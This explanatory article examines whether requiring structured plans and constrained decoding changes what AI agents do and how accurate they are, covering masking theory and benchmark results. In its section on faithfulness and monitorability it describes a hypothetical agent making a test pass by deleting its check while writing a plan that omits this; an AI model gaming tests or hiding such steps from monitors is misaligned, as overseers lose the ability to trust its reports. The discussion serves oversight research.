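# Whether forcing structured plans changes what AI systems actually do

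## Structured plans and the ways a system is made to write them

A structured plan is a list of intended steps that an AI system writes in a fixed form before it starts work. The systems that write such plans run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it run commands, edit files or browse websites and passes the results back to it. Developers often require agents to write a plan first, hoping that breaking a long task into shorter ones will improve the work and that a colleague or a monitoring program can check the plan before the agent does any damage. Having a plan doesn't guarantee either benefit, because a model will fill in almost any form, and the steps it writes may have little to do with the commands it later issues.

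Suppose a developer gives an agent a bug report: a function called `mean` crashes when the list of numbers it receives is empty. The developer requires a reply in JSON, a text format in which named fields hold values, and the agent returns this object:

```json
{
  "plan": [
    {"phase": "navigate",  "step": "open stats.py and find mean()"},
    {"phase": "reproduce", "step": "write a test that calls mean([]) and fails"},
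    {"phase": "patch",     "step": "handle the empty list inside mean()"},
    {"phase": "validate",  "step": "rerun the test and add further cases"}
  ],
  "first_action": "cat stats.py"
}
```

The four phases come from real practice. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that several widely used programming agents have a similar sequence in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every task. The agent first navigates, which means searching for and reading the relevant files. It then reproduces the bug by writing a test that fails because of it. Finally, it patches the program and validates the patch by running that test again, along with new ones.

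### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it to the text and starts the next step. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the token at step $t$:

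$$y_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Everything to the right of the bar already exists when the model writes $y_t$, so later text cannot influence earlier text. In the bug example, the plan comes before `first_action`, so it could affect the command. If the developer swapped the two fields, the model would write `cat stats.py` before the plan, and the plan could only comment on a choice already made.

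When a system writes its plan before its command, the written command can't have influenced the plan, but this order doesn't show that the plan influenced the command. Activity inside the network may already make a certain command more likely before the first word of the plan appears.

Developers set the order of fields through a schema, a formal description of an output's fields and their types. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, the output follows the order of the schema. In the guide's example of a mathematics tutor, the model writes a list of solution steps first and the final answer last. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* describes the same behavior for Gemini 2.5 and later models. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, however, the model writes all required fields before any optional ones, so a developer who lists an optional plan above a required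 action would get the action first.

### The loop of reasoning, action and observation

Most agents work in a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced for language models. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ from its environment, such as the contents of a file, and takes an action $a_t$. The choice depends on the context, the record of everything so far:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

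Yao and colleagues expanded the set of possible actions to include pieces of language, which they called thoughts. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ does not change the environment or produce an observation. It is only added to the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. For question answering, they had the model write a thought before each action. For longer tasks, such as text games, the model could write one at any point. The thoughts were free-form reasoning with no required format. Researchers use the broader term chain of thought for any reasoning text that a model writes before its answer or action.

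A structured plan in this loop is a thought with a prescribed layout. Writing "reproduce" in the plan doesn't run a test, so the word can matter only if it changes what the model writes at a later step. By the thirtieth step of a repair, thousands of lines of code and error messages may follow a four-line plan in the context, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan's influence may fade as that material accumulates.

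### Ways to obtain a plan

The simplest method is to ask for a plan in the prompt. Terminus 2, the reference agent for a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench, has a prompt that requests a JSON object at every step, with an analysis, a plan, a batch of commands and a marker for whether the task is complete. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes this format, and *Terminal-World* (2026) reproduces the wording. The plan field contains the question "What commands will you run and why?" and an instruction to be specific about what each command should accomplish. If the model adds text outside the JSON, the software issues a warning and continues. The model writes a new plan each turn, covering only the next few commands. The agent repairing `mean` writes one plan for the whole job, which leaves far more room for its actions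 to depart from the plan.

A schema with a plan field makes the request precise enough for a program to check. The schema for the bug example could require a list called `plan`, limit each `phase` to one of four words, and require `first_action` to be text. If the program only checks replies after they are written, the developer still has to reject and retry some invalid ones. OpenAI's older JSON mode, for instance, ensures that the output is valid JSON but not that it contains the right fields.

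Constrained decoding removes most of the retries by blocking every token that would break the required format. As *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes, before the model draws each token, the software works out from the schema and the text so far which tokens could still lead to a valid object, and masks the rest. Masking affects the probabilities in ways that need a separate mathematical treatment. In the `phase` slot of the example, the model could write "navigate" or "patch" but not "think about it". Implementations vary a good deal in how much of the schema language they support. When Geng and colleagues tested six of them on about 10,000 real schemas, the best supported twice as many schemas as the worst.

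The guarantee covers only the output's form. OpenAI warns that schema-valid output can still contain mistakes, and that a model may invent content when the input is unrelated to the schema. A required plan can also be left empty, because a field of type "text" accepts an empty string and Anthropic's service does not support minimum string lengths. The service does let a developer require a list to have at least one item.

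The last method splits the work into stages. A planner, often the same model under a different prompt, writes the plan. The software then passes the plan to an executor, which chooses and carries out actions one at a time. For *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) built agents of this type for household text games, web browsing and software repair.

Commercial services tend to combine these methods. When a developer turns on structured outputs, Anthropic's service automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format. Runs with and without constrained decoding on that service therefore also differ in their prompts.

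Many current models also reason at length before the visible reply begins, and Anthropic's format constraints do not apply to that reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers cannot switch it off on the company's strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and the service never returns the raw text. Developers see at most a summary written by a different model. Such a model therefore fills in the plan field after free-form reasoning that may already have settled what to do. Developers also cannot easily move the reasoning into the schema, because Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists a "reasoning", "thinking" or "trace" field in JSON output among the common causes of a refused request. They may still ask for a short explanation, and a four-step plan like the one above probably counts as one, though a field that asked for all the thinking behind each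 step probably would not.

### Instructed, declared and enforced plans

Plans differ greatly in how tightly they bind an agent. An instructed plan comes from the developers, who usually put it in the prompt. The four phases in a programming agent's system prompt are an example, which Liu and colleagues call "advisory" because nothing stops the agent from patching first. A declared plan is one the agent writes before acting, like the object about `mean`. With an enforced plan, surrounding software carries out the steps, so the model cannot silently skip or reorder them.

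The experiments of Oota and colleagues show how software can enforce a plan that a model declares. In one condition, the model wrote a plan and the software passed it to an ordinary ReAct executor, which could see the plan but was free to ignore it. In another, the model declared one of four planning modes, and a fixed rule sent the task to a program built for that mode. The "predefined" program followed a complete plan without revising it, while the "sequential" program revised the remaining steps after each observation. The "hierarchical" program split the task into subgoals and gave them to separate workers, and the "search" program tried several candidate plans and kept the most promising run. The underlying model and the available actions stayed the same throughout, so the conditions differed in whether the model or the software controlled the sequence of steps.

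Enforcement controls the order of the steps but not their content. If software stopped the bug-fixing agent from editing `stats.py` until a reproduction test existed, the agent could still write a test that has nothing to do with empty lists. It could also use up its allotted steps before reaching validation. When actions follow an enforced plan in order, they do so because of the software, so this isn't evidence that the model would follow a plan without enforcement.

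The categories also overlap. If the system prompt names the four phases, the agent's declared plan may do little more than copy an instructed one. If the schema fixes the phase names and their order, the model contributes only the wording of each step.

### Five questions about one plan

When someone reports that structured plans "work", the claim could mean any of several things. For the agent repairing `mean`, they are:

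1. Is the answer better? The comparison is between how often the agent fixes the bug when it must write the plan and how often it does so otherwise.
2. Do the actions match the plan? Researchers call the degree of match plan adherence.
3. Did the plan cause the actions? Had the plan left out "reproduce", would the agent have skipped the test?
4. Does the text reveal misbehaviour? The agent might make its test pass by deleting the line that checks the result. A monitor, meaning a person or program that reads an agent's text, actions or both to detect misbehaviour or failure, may or may not be able to tell from what the agent wrote.
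5. Do human reviewers judge better? With the plan in front of them, they might approve more of the good patches and reject more of the bad ones, or they might not.

A yes to the second question does not establish a yes to the third. Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the system prompt and found that agents fell back on workflows learned in training, which overlapped with the standard plan to varying degrees. An agent with those habits may navigate, reproduce, patch and validate in that order whether or not it has written the steps down, so it could follow its plan perfectly without the plan affecting what it does. To find out whether the plan has an effect, researchers have to change it and see whether the actions change too.

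Following a plan is also different from succeeding at the task. An agent can fail because it followed a bad plan exactly, and it is right to abandon its plan if it opens `stats.py` and finds that the fault is in another file.

The third and fourth questions correspond to two properties that researchers have often treated as one. Faithfulness is whether written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer or action. Monitorability is how well a given monitor can predict or detect a behaviour from the text. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) that nobody can yet observe faithfulness directly, because nobody can fully interpret a network's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Researchers therefore use stand-ins. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*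 (2026) tests faithfulness by giving a predictor the model's reasoning and answer on one input and asking it to guess the answer on a similar input. It tests monitorability by introducing something that changes the model's answer, then checking whether a monitor can detect that influence from the reasoning alone.

A plan can be accurate and still useless to a monitor. If an agent intends to delete the check from its test, the plan "rerun the test and add further cases" may be true, but it omits the deletion, which is what the monitor needs to know about. Emmons and colleagues separate legibility, whether a person can follow the text, from coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. When they deleted important steps from good chains of thought, an automated grader's coverage scores fell, while its legibility scores often stayed high. A schema mainly affects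 legibility, because it can require the agent to label its steps but can't ensure that the agent lists all of them.

A text can also be useful for monitoring a model's behaviour without being a true account of what caused it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a small, balanced set of factual questions with hints attributed to an authority. A monitor correctly separated the cases in which the model's answer changed from those in which it did not, although nobody had verified that the reasoning was faithful.

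A reviewer who sees only the plan has to guess from its appearance whether the work will go well. Oota and colleagues put a language model in roughly that position by having it grade plans for ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, on a scale from 0 to 3. Across tasks, the correlation between grade and success never exceeded 0.181 in absolute value. The correlation may be weak partly because the grades varied little, with all but one of the average scores between 2.4 and 2.9. Human reviewers may do better than this judge, particularly if they also see the patch, but a plan that reads well is poor evidence that they will.

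## What probability theory says about masking tokens

When constrained decoding blocks a token, the rules of probability determine how the probability the model had placed on it is redistributed among the tokens still allowed. We can therefore partly answer whether a required format makes answers better or worse without relying on benchmarks.

### Masking and the distribution it should match

As before, $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at step $t$ and $p$ gives the model's probabilities. Let $y_{<t}$ be the tokens written so far and $A(y_{<t})$ the set of tokens that the format still allows next. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining ones by their sum $Z_t$, so that they add up to one again:

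$$q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[\,y_t \in A(y_{<t})\,]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{v \in A(y_{<t})} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum $Z_t$ is the allowed mass at step $t$, the probability that the model had already placed on tokens that fit the format.

Developers who turn on constrained decoding probably have a different distribution in mind. They want whatever the model would have written, minus the invalid outputs. With $L$ for the set of valid outputs, that ideal target is

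$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\;\mathbf{1}[\,y \in L\,]}{\sum_{y' \in L} p(y' \mid x)}$$

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the task of sampling from this target "grammar-aligned decoding" in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. One exact method is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely, discards the output if it is invalid, and repeats until a valid one appears. The expected number of attempts is one divided by the total probability of all valid outputs, as Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. This makes the method impractical for a long output in a format the model rarely produces unprompted.

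Masking rescales the model's token probabilities at every step, by an amount that depends on what the model has written so far, whereas the ideal target is obtained by rescaling the probabilities of complete outputs once.

### A two-token example

Suppose every output is two tokens long. The first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the format allows both. Each first token has exactly one valid second token, which the model produces with probability 0.1 after A and probability 1 after B.

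| Output | Model without a mask | Masking | Ideal target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid string starting with A | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.06 / 0.46 ≈ 0.13 |
| Valid string starting with B | 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.46 ≈ 0.87 |
| Invalid string | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |

The mask removes nothing at the first step, so the software picks A 60% of the time. After A, it blocks the continuation the model would almost always have written and forces the unlikely one. This moves all 0.54 of the invalid probability to the A string, although without the mask the model would have produced the B string nearly seven times as often as the A string.

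To hit the target, the software would have to know, before choosing the first token, how likely the model is to finish validly after each option. Park and colleagues call this quantity expected future grammaticality. With $c(y_{\le t})$ for that chance, the exact rule is

$$p^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot c(y_{\le t})$$

In the example, the rule gives A a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 and B a weight of 0.4 × 1, which normalize to probabilities of about 0.13 and 0.87. Masking is equivalent to setting $c$ to 1 for every allowed token. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that masking matches the ideal only when all the allowed tokens at a step have the same chance of a valid finish. A field that accepts any text comes close to meeting this condition, while one with a short list of permitted phrases can be far from it.

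Park and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Mixtral. They prompted it to write a binary string ending in 1, which it did about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit strings that start with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. The model chose 0 as the first digit about half the time, after which the grammar allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the case by making every digit equally likely. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so each should have probability 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

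Nie and colleagues measured how far masking strays from the ideal in Qwen3-8B, a model with downloadable weights. They used total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0.47 in the two-token example. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings. It reached 0.996 for strings of balanced brackets, an extreme case in which the model had about a one in ten million chance of writing a valid string without masking.

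### Getting closer to the target

Nie and colleagues also show that computing the exact chance of a valid finish is #P-hard for general grammars, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a difficult search problem. Practical methods therefore estimate this chance.

After each output, Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimates for that output's openings. In the two-token example, after a single A output ASAp would record that the model had put 0.9 on forbidden continuations, and the next draw would pick A with probability 0.13. Real grammars have far more openings, so ASAp needs many samples. Loula and colleagues instead extend several partial outputs in parallel, weight each by the product of the allowed masses along its path, copy those with high weights and drop the rest. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024)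 treats masking and ASAp as two ends of one family. When the model reaches a forbidden token, masking steps back by just that token, ASAp goes back to the beginning, and the paper's proposed method goes back a random distance.

Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to predict the correction from information the masking software already keeps about its position in the grammar. On average, their method's divergence from the ideal target was between a fifth and a quarter of masking's. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

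Ordinary masking also ignores the limit on output length. It blocks a token only if no valid output of any length could follow. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, give the example of a model that keeps opening braces. The mask allows each one, but the output is invalid if the model reaches the limit before closing every brace. They propose a stricter mask that also checks whether a valid output still fits within the remaining tokens.

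A method can come closer to the ideal target and still be wrong more often. If the A string were the correct answer, masking would produce it 60% of the time, while sampling from the ideal target would produce it only 13% of the time. The target is better only to the extent that the model gives correct outputs more probability than incorrect ones. On four tasks, including data-science code and database queries, Loula and colleagues found that the best-performing methods also came closest to the target, so the model's own probabilities seem worth preserving on those tasks.

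### Why masking cannot make the correct answer less likely

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove something that seems at first to conflict with all this. Fix the prompt $x$ and the reasoning $r$ that the model wrote before its answer, and apply the mask only to the answer. The probability of a complete valid answer $y$ under masking is the product of its step probabilities, and each of those is the model's own probability divided by the allowed mass:

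$$q(y \mid x, r) = \prod_{t} \frac{p(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t})}{Z_t} = \frac{p(y \mid x, r)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

Each $Z_t$ is a share of probability, so it is at most 1, and so is their product. Dividing by such a number cannot make the result smaller. If the format allows the correct answer $y^*$, then

$$q(y^* \mid x, r) \;\ge\; p(y^* \mid x, r)$$

The inequality is strict whenever the mask removes at least one token that had nonzero probability along the path to $y^*$. A tighter constraint can therefore help more. For example, if a developer knows the answer is a whole number between 0 and 999, a mask that enforces this range removes wrong answers as well as broken syntax.

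The proof concerns random sampling, but the result also holds when the software always takes the most likely token. If the model's unmasked output is valid, the mask allows every token in it, and each remains the most likely choice, so the output stays the same.

The two-token example is consistent with this. If the B string is correct, the model writes it with probability 0.4 with or without a mask, though the ideal target would have more than doubled that. If the A string is correct, masking raises its probability from 0.06 to 0.6. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity and warns that masking multiplies the probabilities of valid strings by different factors. In the example, the factor is ten for the A string and one for the B string, so a wrong answer can overtake the right one without the right one losing any probability.

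If the correct answer is B, a developer would still notice a difference. Without a mask, 54% of the replies are visibly broken, and the developer can reject them and try again. This rejection sampling yields B 87% of the time, after an average of about 2.2 attempts. With the mask, every reply parses, but 60% are wrong. Masking is never worse than a single unmasked attempt by the theorem's scoring, but it can be much worse than checking and retrying.

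### What the result assumes

The theorem depends largely on how answers are scored. Nguyen and colleagues count an answer that the program cannot parse as wrong, even if a person could read the correct value in it. For example, if a model returns a correct JSON object inside a Markdown code fence (the rows of backticks that chat models often put around code), they count the reply as a failure because their schema doesn't allow the fence. They acknowledge that this may seem harsh. Someone who accepts fenced replies has to write a schema that allows them, or the theorem no longer applies. Mixtral's fall from 90% to 30% doesn't refute the theorem for the same reason. Many of the strings behind the 90% had the wrong length for the grammar, so they would have counted as wrong under the theorem's scoring.

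The format must also allow the correct answer, which is easy when the answer field accepts any text but harder for program code. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) examines a case in which decoding constrained by TypeScript's type rules did worse than unconstrained decoding, and argues that a mismatch between the constraint and the language itself hurts performance. The theorem is also about token sequences, and a model can usually write the same text with several of them. A mask breaks the theorem's assumption if it permits the right characters but blocks the model's usual way of splitting them into tokens. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this kind of misalignment can reduce accuracy significantly.

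Many tasks have more than one correct answer. The inequality extends to a set of answers if the format allows all of them, because each one's probability stays the same or rises. If the format allows only some, the set's total probability can fall. For example, a crashing `mean` function has many good patches, and a schema that required a one-line fix would exclude a lot of them.

For structured plans, the most important assumption is that the reasoning stays fixed and the mask never touches it. A plan field breaks this assumption, since the plan is part of what the model writes on the way to its action. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three cases for constraints on reasoning:

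- The constraint excludes every line of reasoning that leads to the correct answer. Accuracy falls to zero.
- The constraint keeps only the reasoning that leads to the correct answer. Accuracy becomes perfect.
- The constraint keeps some good reasoning and some bad. Accuracy can go either way.

Almost every real plan format falls into the third case, where a mask can either help or hurt. Suppose the two tokens in the example form a plan instead of an answer, with invented success rates. The valid A plan leads to the right action 50% of the time and the B plan 70% of the time. Without a mask, the model also writes plans that start with A but continue in prose that the schema forbids, and it does this 54% of the time. If those prose plans succeed 80% of the time, the agent's overall success rate is 74% without the mask and 58% with it. If they succeed only 30% of the time, the mask raises the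 overall rate from 47% to 58%. The mask replaces the prose plans with valid A plans, so its effect depends on which of the two works better, and that can't be determined from probability theory alone.

### Formats that leave no room to reason

A format can also cause errors by making the model answer too soon. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, a model had to solve $3(2x-1) = 81$ and reply with a JSON object containing only an answer. The constrained model wrote 27, which is the value of $2x-1$, an intermediate step. When the model first wrote an unconstrained draft and then filled in the JSON with the draft in its context, it wrote the correct answer, 14.

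None of the sampling corrections described above would reliably fix this error. Every valid output starts with the same brace, quotation marks and field name, so those forced tokens scale the probabilities of all valid answers equally, and the ideal target still gives 27 a higher probability than 14, just as masking does. Fixing the error requires different text before the answer. The example also doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares two ways of writing the answer after the same reasoning, because in the example only one model reasoned before answering.

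*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this observation as a theorem about what a model can compute. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each token, so the number of consecutive operations behind one token doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Writing intermediate tokens lets the model build on earlier results. If the format permits only a finite list of answers, such as yes or no, the model has to answer within a fixed number of tokens, however large the problem is.

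The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve, using gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a model restricted to a finite list of answers can solve only problems in this class. They give an example of a problem that is probably outside it, which is deciding whether a directed graph contains a path from one given point to another. A restricted model cannot solve this problem for graphs of every size unless TC⁰ equals a larger class called NL, and most specialists doubt that the two are equal. With room for intermediate steps, a suitable model can imitate any step-by-step computation, using about one token per step. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) likewise reports that essentially all known results place models without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, while models with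 one can go well beyond it.

The argument concerns problems that grow without bound, so it doesn't establish how large a graph must be before a particular model fails. The positive half shows that some model could use the extra room, but a given trained model may not. The negative half covers only finite sets of outputs, so it doesn't apply to a plan field that accepts text of any length, and such a field itself provides room for reasoning. The theorem would apply to a schema that limited the plan to a few steps chosen from four phase names and the action to a fixed menu. Even then, a model that reasons freely before the constrained reply begins has the room it needs.

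Banerjee and colleagues remedy this by changing the grammar. They replace $G$, which describes the valid answers, with $G_a \to R\,G$, where $R$ is a stretch of reasoning and the answer must still fit $G$. In their practical version, also called CRANE, the model writes freely until it produces an opening marker such as `<<`. The software then applies the mask until the closing marker `>>`. After that the model writes freely again, so it can also use the markers around intermediate expressions.

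They tested it with nine open-weight models on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are formulas. The table shows the percentage of correct formulas for four of the models.

| Model | No mask, no reasoning | Mask, no reasoning | No mask, with reasoning | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27 | 29 | 29 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 | 13 | 21 | 31 |
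| QwQ-32B | 37 | 38 | 43 | 46 |

The first two columns are close, as expected from the theorem of Nguyen and colleagues. Across all nine models, masking an answer given without reasoning changed accuracy by −1 to +5 percentage points. CRANE beat masking alone by 3 to 18 points and unmasked reasoning by 2 to 10. Some of its advantage over unmasked reasoning probably comes from cleaner syntax. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of formulas that parsed rose from 82% to 94%.

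A second test, in which models translated English arguments into formal logic, fits the same explanation. Its grammar already allowed reasoning inside comments, and plain masking beat unmasked reasoning for all three models tested. CRANE added another 3 to 7 points. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the gains may differ in size for current models.

Reddy and colleagues propose a similar remedy that uses two passes instead of one. The model first writes a draft, which can be a plan, an outline or ordinary reasoning, and then produces the constrained output with the draft in its context. On GSM8K, another set of school mathematics problems, this raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy under a strict JSON format from 15.2% to 39.0%.

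### What the format request does before any masking

All the results so far take the prompt as given. In practice, a developer who wants a structured plan usually asks for one as well as enforcing it, and the request is in the context from the first token. The overall chance of a correct answer is an average over the reasoning that the model might write:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x)\; q(y^* \mid x, r)$$

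Nguyen and colleagues show that masking cannot lower the second factor. A request for JSON changes $x$ and therefore the first factor, the probability of each line of reasoning. The model might reason more briefly, skip steps or organise its work better, and no theorem determines which. The request may well have a larger effect than the mask. In tests of open-weight models, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (*The Format Tax*, 2026) attribute an average loss of 3.9 percentage points to the request and 1.6 to the mask.

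## Accuracy tests with and without a required format

Asking for JSON changes the prompt, and turning on constrained decoding also changes how the software picks tokens. Early benchmark tests tended to change both at once, often along with the order of the fields, so nobody could tell which change had lowered the scores. Later experiments vary fewer things at a time and show fairly specifically when a required format lowers accuracy.

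### The 2024 dispute

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-3-8B, on reasoning and classification tasks. The reasoning tasks were GSM8K's school mathematics problems, a puzzle about people repeatedly swapping objects, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of a list of names. The models answered in prose, in a format requested in the prompt, or in JSON mode, a setting that makes the service return JSON. On the reasoning tasks, scores were mostly lower with stricter formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 76% on GSM8K in prose and 75% when the prompt asked for JSON without specifying the fields. When the prompt also specified the fields, the average fell to 49%.

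Some of the accuracy losses probably came from broken syntax. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified the fields, but about 60% of its JSON replies to GSM8K did not parse, which could account for nearly all of the drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no such errors, so they don't explain its loss. On the classification tasks, JSON mode often did as well as prose or better, and Gemini 1.5 Flash got much better at choosing among 49 medical diagnoses. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped there by narrowing the possible answers.

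Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the prompts were not comparable. Kurt works for .txt, which published the reply in November 2024. The company develops the constrained-decoding library Outlines, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The objection is still a good one, because one recorded JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields. Kurt gave LLaMA-3-8B a full JSON prompt with a worked example and changed only whether the mask was on. Accuracy was 73% without the mask and 77% with it, whereas the 2024 chart had shown less than 10% for JSON mode. The four-point gap is about six answers out of 150, too few to show that masking helps, but the 77% does show that requiring JSON need not drastically lower accuracy.

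Kurt also scored one set of recorded prose replies in three ways. The model scored 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with a second language model that extracted the answers, and 61% with a looser set of patterns. The scoring method alone therefore changed the result by as much as 26 points.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, found further faults in the 2024 prompts. For the swapping puzzle, two of the task descriptions asked for one of "four" choices but listed seven, and some worked examples belonged to unrelated questions. These faults make the size of the 2024 losses unreliable, but the losses were real. They also appeared in later tests with cleaner prompts, though they were mostly smaller.

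### Separating the request from the mask

Lee and colleagues had ten models answer the same questions once in prose, once with a prompt that asked for a format, and once with that prompt plus a mask. Any difference between the first two conditions comes from the request, and any further difference in the third comes from the mask. The questions were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a markup language for scientific documents), each with a reasoning field followed by an answer field. In the main runs, the models did not reason before the visible reply.

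Six of the models have downloadable weights and between 3 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Their average results were:

| Condition | Replies in a valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and masked | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Lee and colleagues then tested each combination of model, task, format and decoding method separately. Of the 144 combinations, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and 4 a significant gain. Chance would produce three or four significant results in each direction, which could explain the gains but not the losses. Mathematics accounted for 40 of the losses and science for 6, though the science test had only 198 questions, which also makes differences harder to detect.

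Asking for the format caused most of the accuracy loss. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it before a token mask enforced the format.

In these scores, a correct answer counts even inside a broken object. The proof that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely counts such an answer as wrong and assumes that the mask doesn't change the reasoning, so the further loss of 1.6 points under the mask doesn't contradict it. For a developer whose program rejects invalid replies, the rise in valid replies from 56% to 92% would probably outweigh the small loss in correct answers.

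One possible reason models do worse at mathematics when asked for JSON is that they write less working. In 71% of the paired replies, the structured version was shorter than the prose version, and the median reply was 162 tokens shorter. Answers that had been correct in prose went wrong least often when the two replies were about equally long, and more than 40% of the time when the format had shortened or lengthened the reply most.

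This evidence is weaker than it looks. When the prompt requested a format, about 24% of the answers that were correct in prose became wrong, which is nearly 15% of all questions. Average accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so the answers to roughly 11% of questions must have changed from wrong to right. Each model answered each question once, with random sampling, so a good part of the change in both directions is probably chance. Hard questions may also produce replies that vary more in both length and correctness, so the two could change together without length being the cause.

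The scoring method also affected the measured loss here. In mathematics, the average loss was 10.1 points when a fixed program extracted the answers. It was only 6.6 points when a language model judged whether each answer was mathematically equivalent to the correct one, because the program had missed correct answers inside markup.

Results for the commercial models varied more. The request alone lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by 5.2 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost nothing on average, and the last two gained on the logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues read samples of the puzzles that these two models solved only in a structured format. In prose, the models had mostly made reasoning errors, which suggests that the template helped them work through the clues in order. Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, also gained on the puzzles, but because the required reasoning field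 kept it from guessing. In prose, 16% of its replies were quick guesses without any reasoning.

A plan is also a piece of writing, so the effect of format on writing quality matters too. Lee and colleagues asked five models for 500 open-ended pieces in LaTeX, and a judge model rated most of them clearly worse than the prose versions. The ratings barely changed after the researchers stripped out the markup, so appearance alone doesn't explain the lower ratings. Writing in prose first and then reformatting recovered much of the loss for most of the models, but reasoning before the reply did not. The test covered only LaTeX, a heavier format than the JSON that most agents use, so the loss may be smaller for an ordinary plan field.

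### Two opposite results for Claude Haiku 4.5

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reports a very large loss of accuracy for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models that Lee and colleagues found unharmed. Fan gave four commercial models 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics collection. The first prompt was a one-sentence instruction to reason step by step. The second required a long JSON object in which the model restates the problem, lists the known values, describes an approach, works through checked steps and gives the answer. The third required the same content in labelled sections of ordinary prose. Because the last two prompts require much the same work, the gap between their results gives a better estimate of how much the JSON itself reduces accuracy.

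| Model | Short prose prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Long JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The extra detail lowered Haiku's accuracy by 8 points, and the JSON format lowered it by another 28. Fan's general explanation is that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, and that strong models have enough for both.

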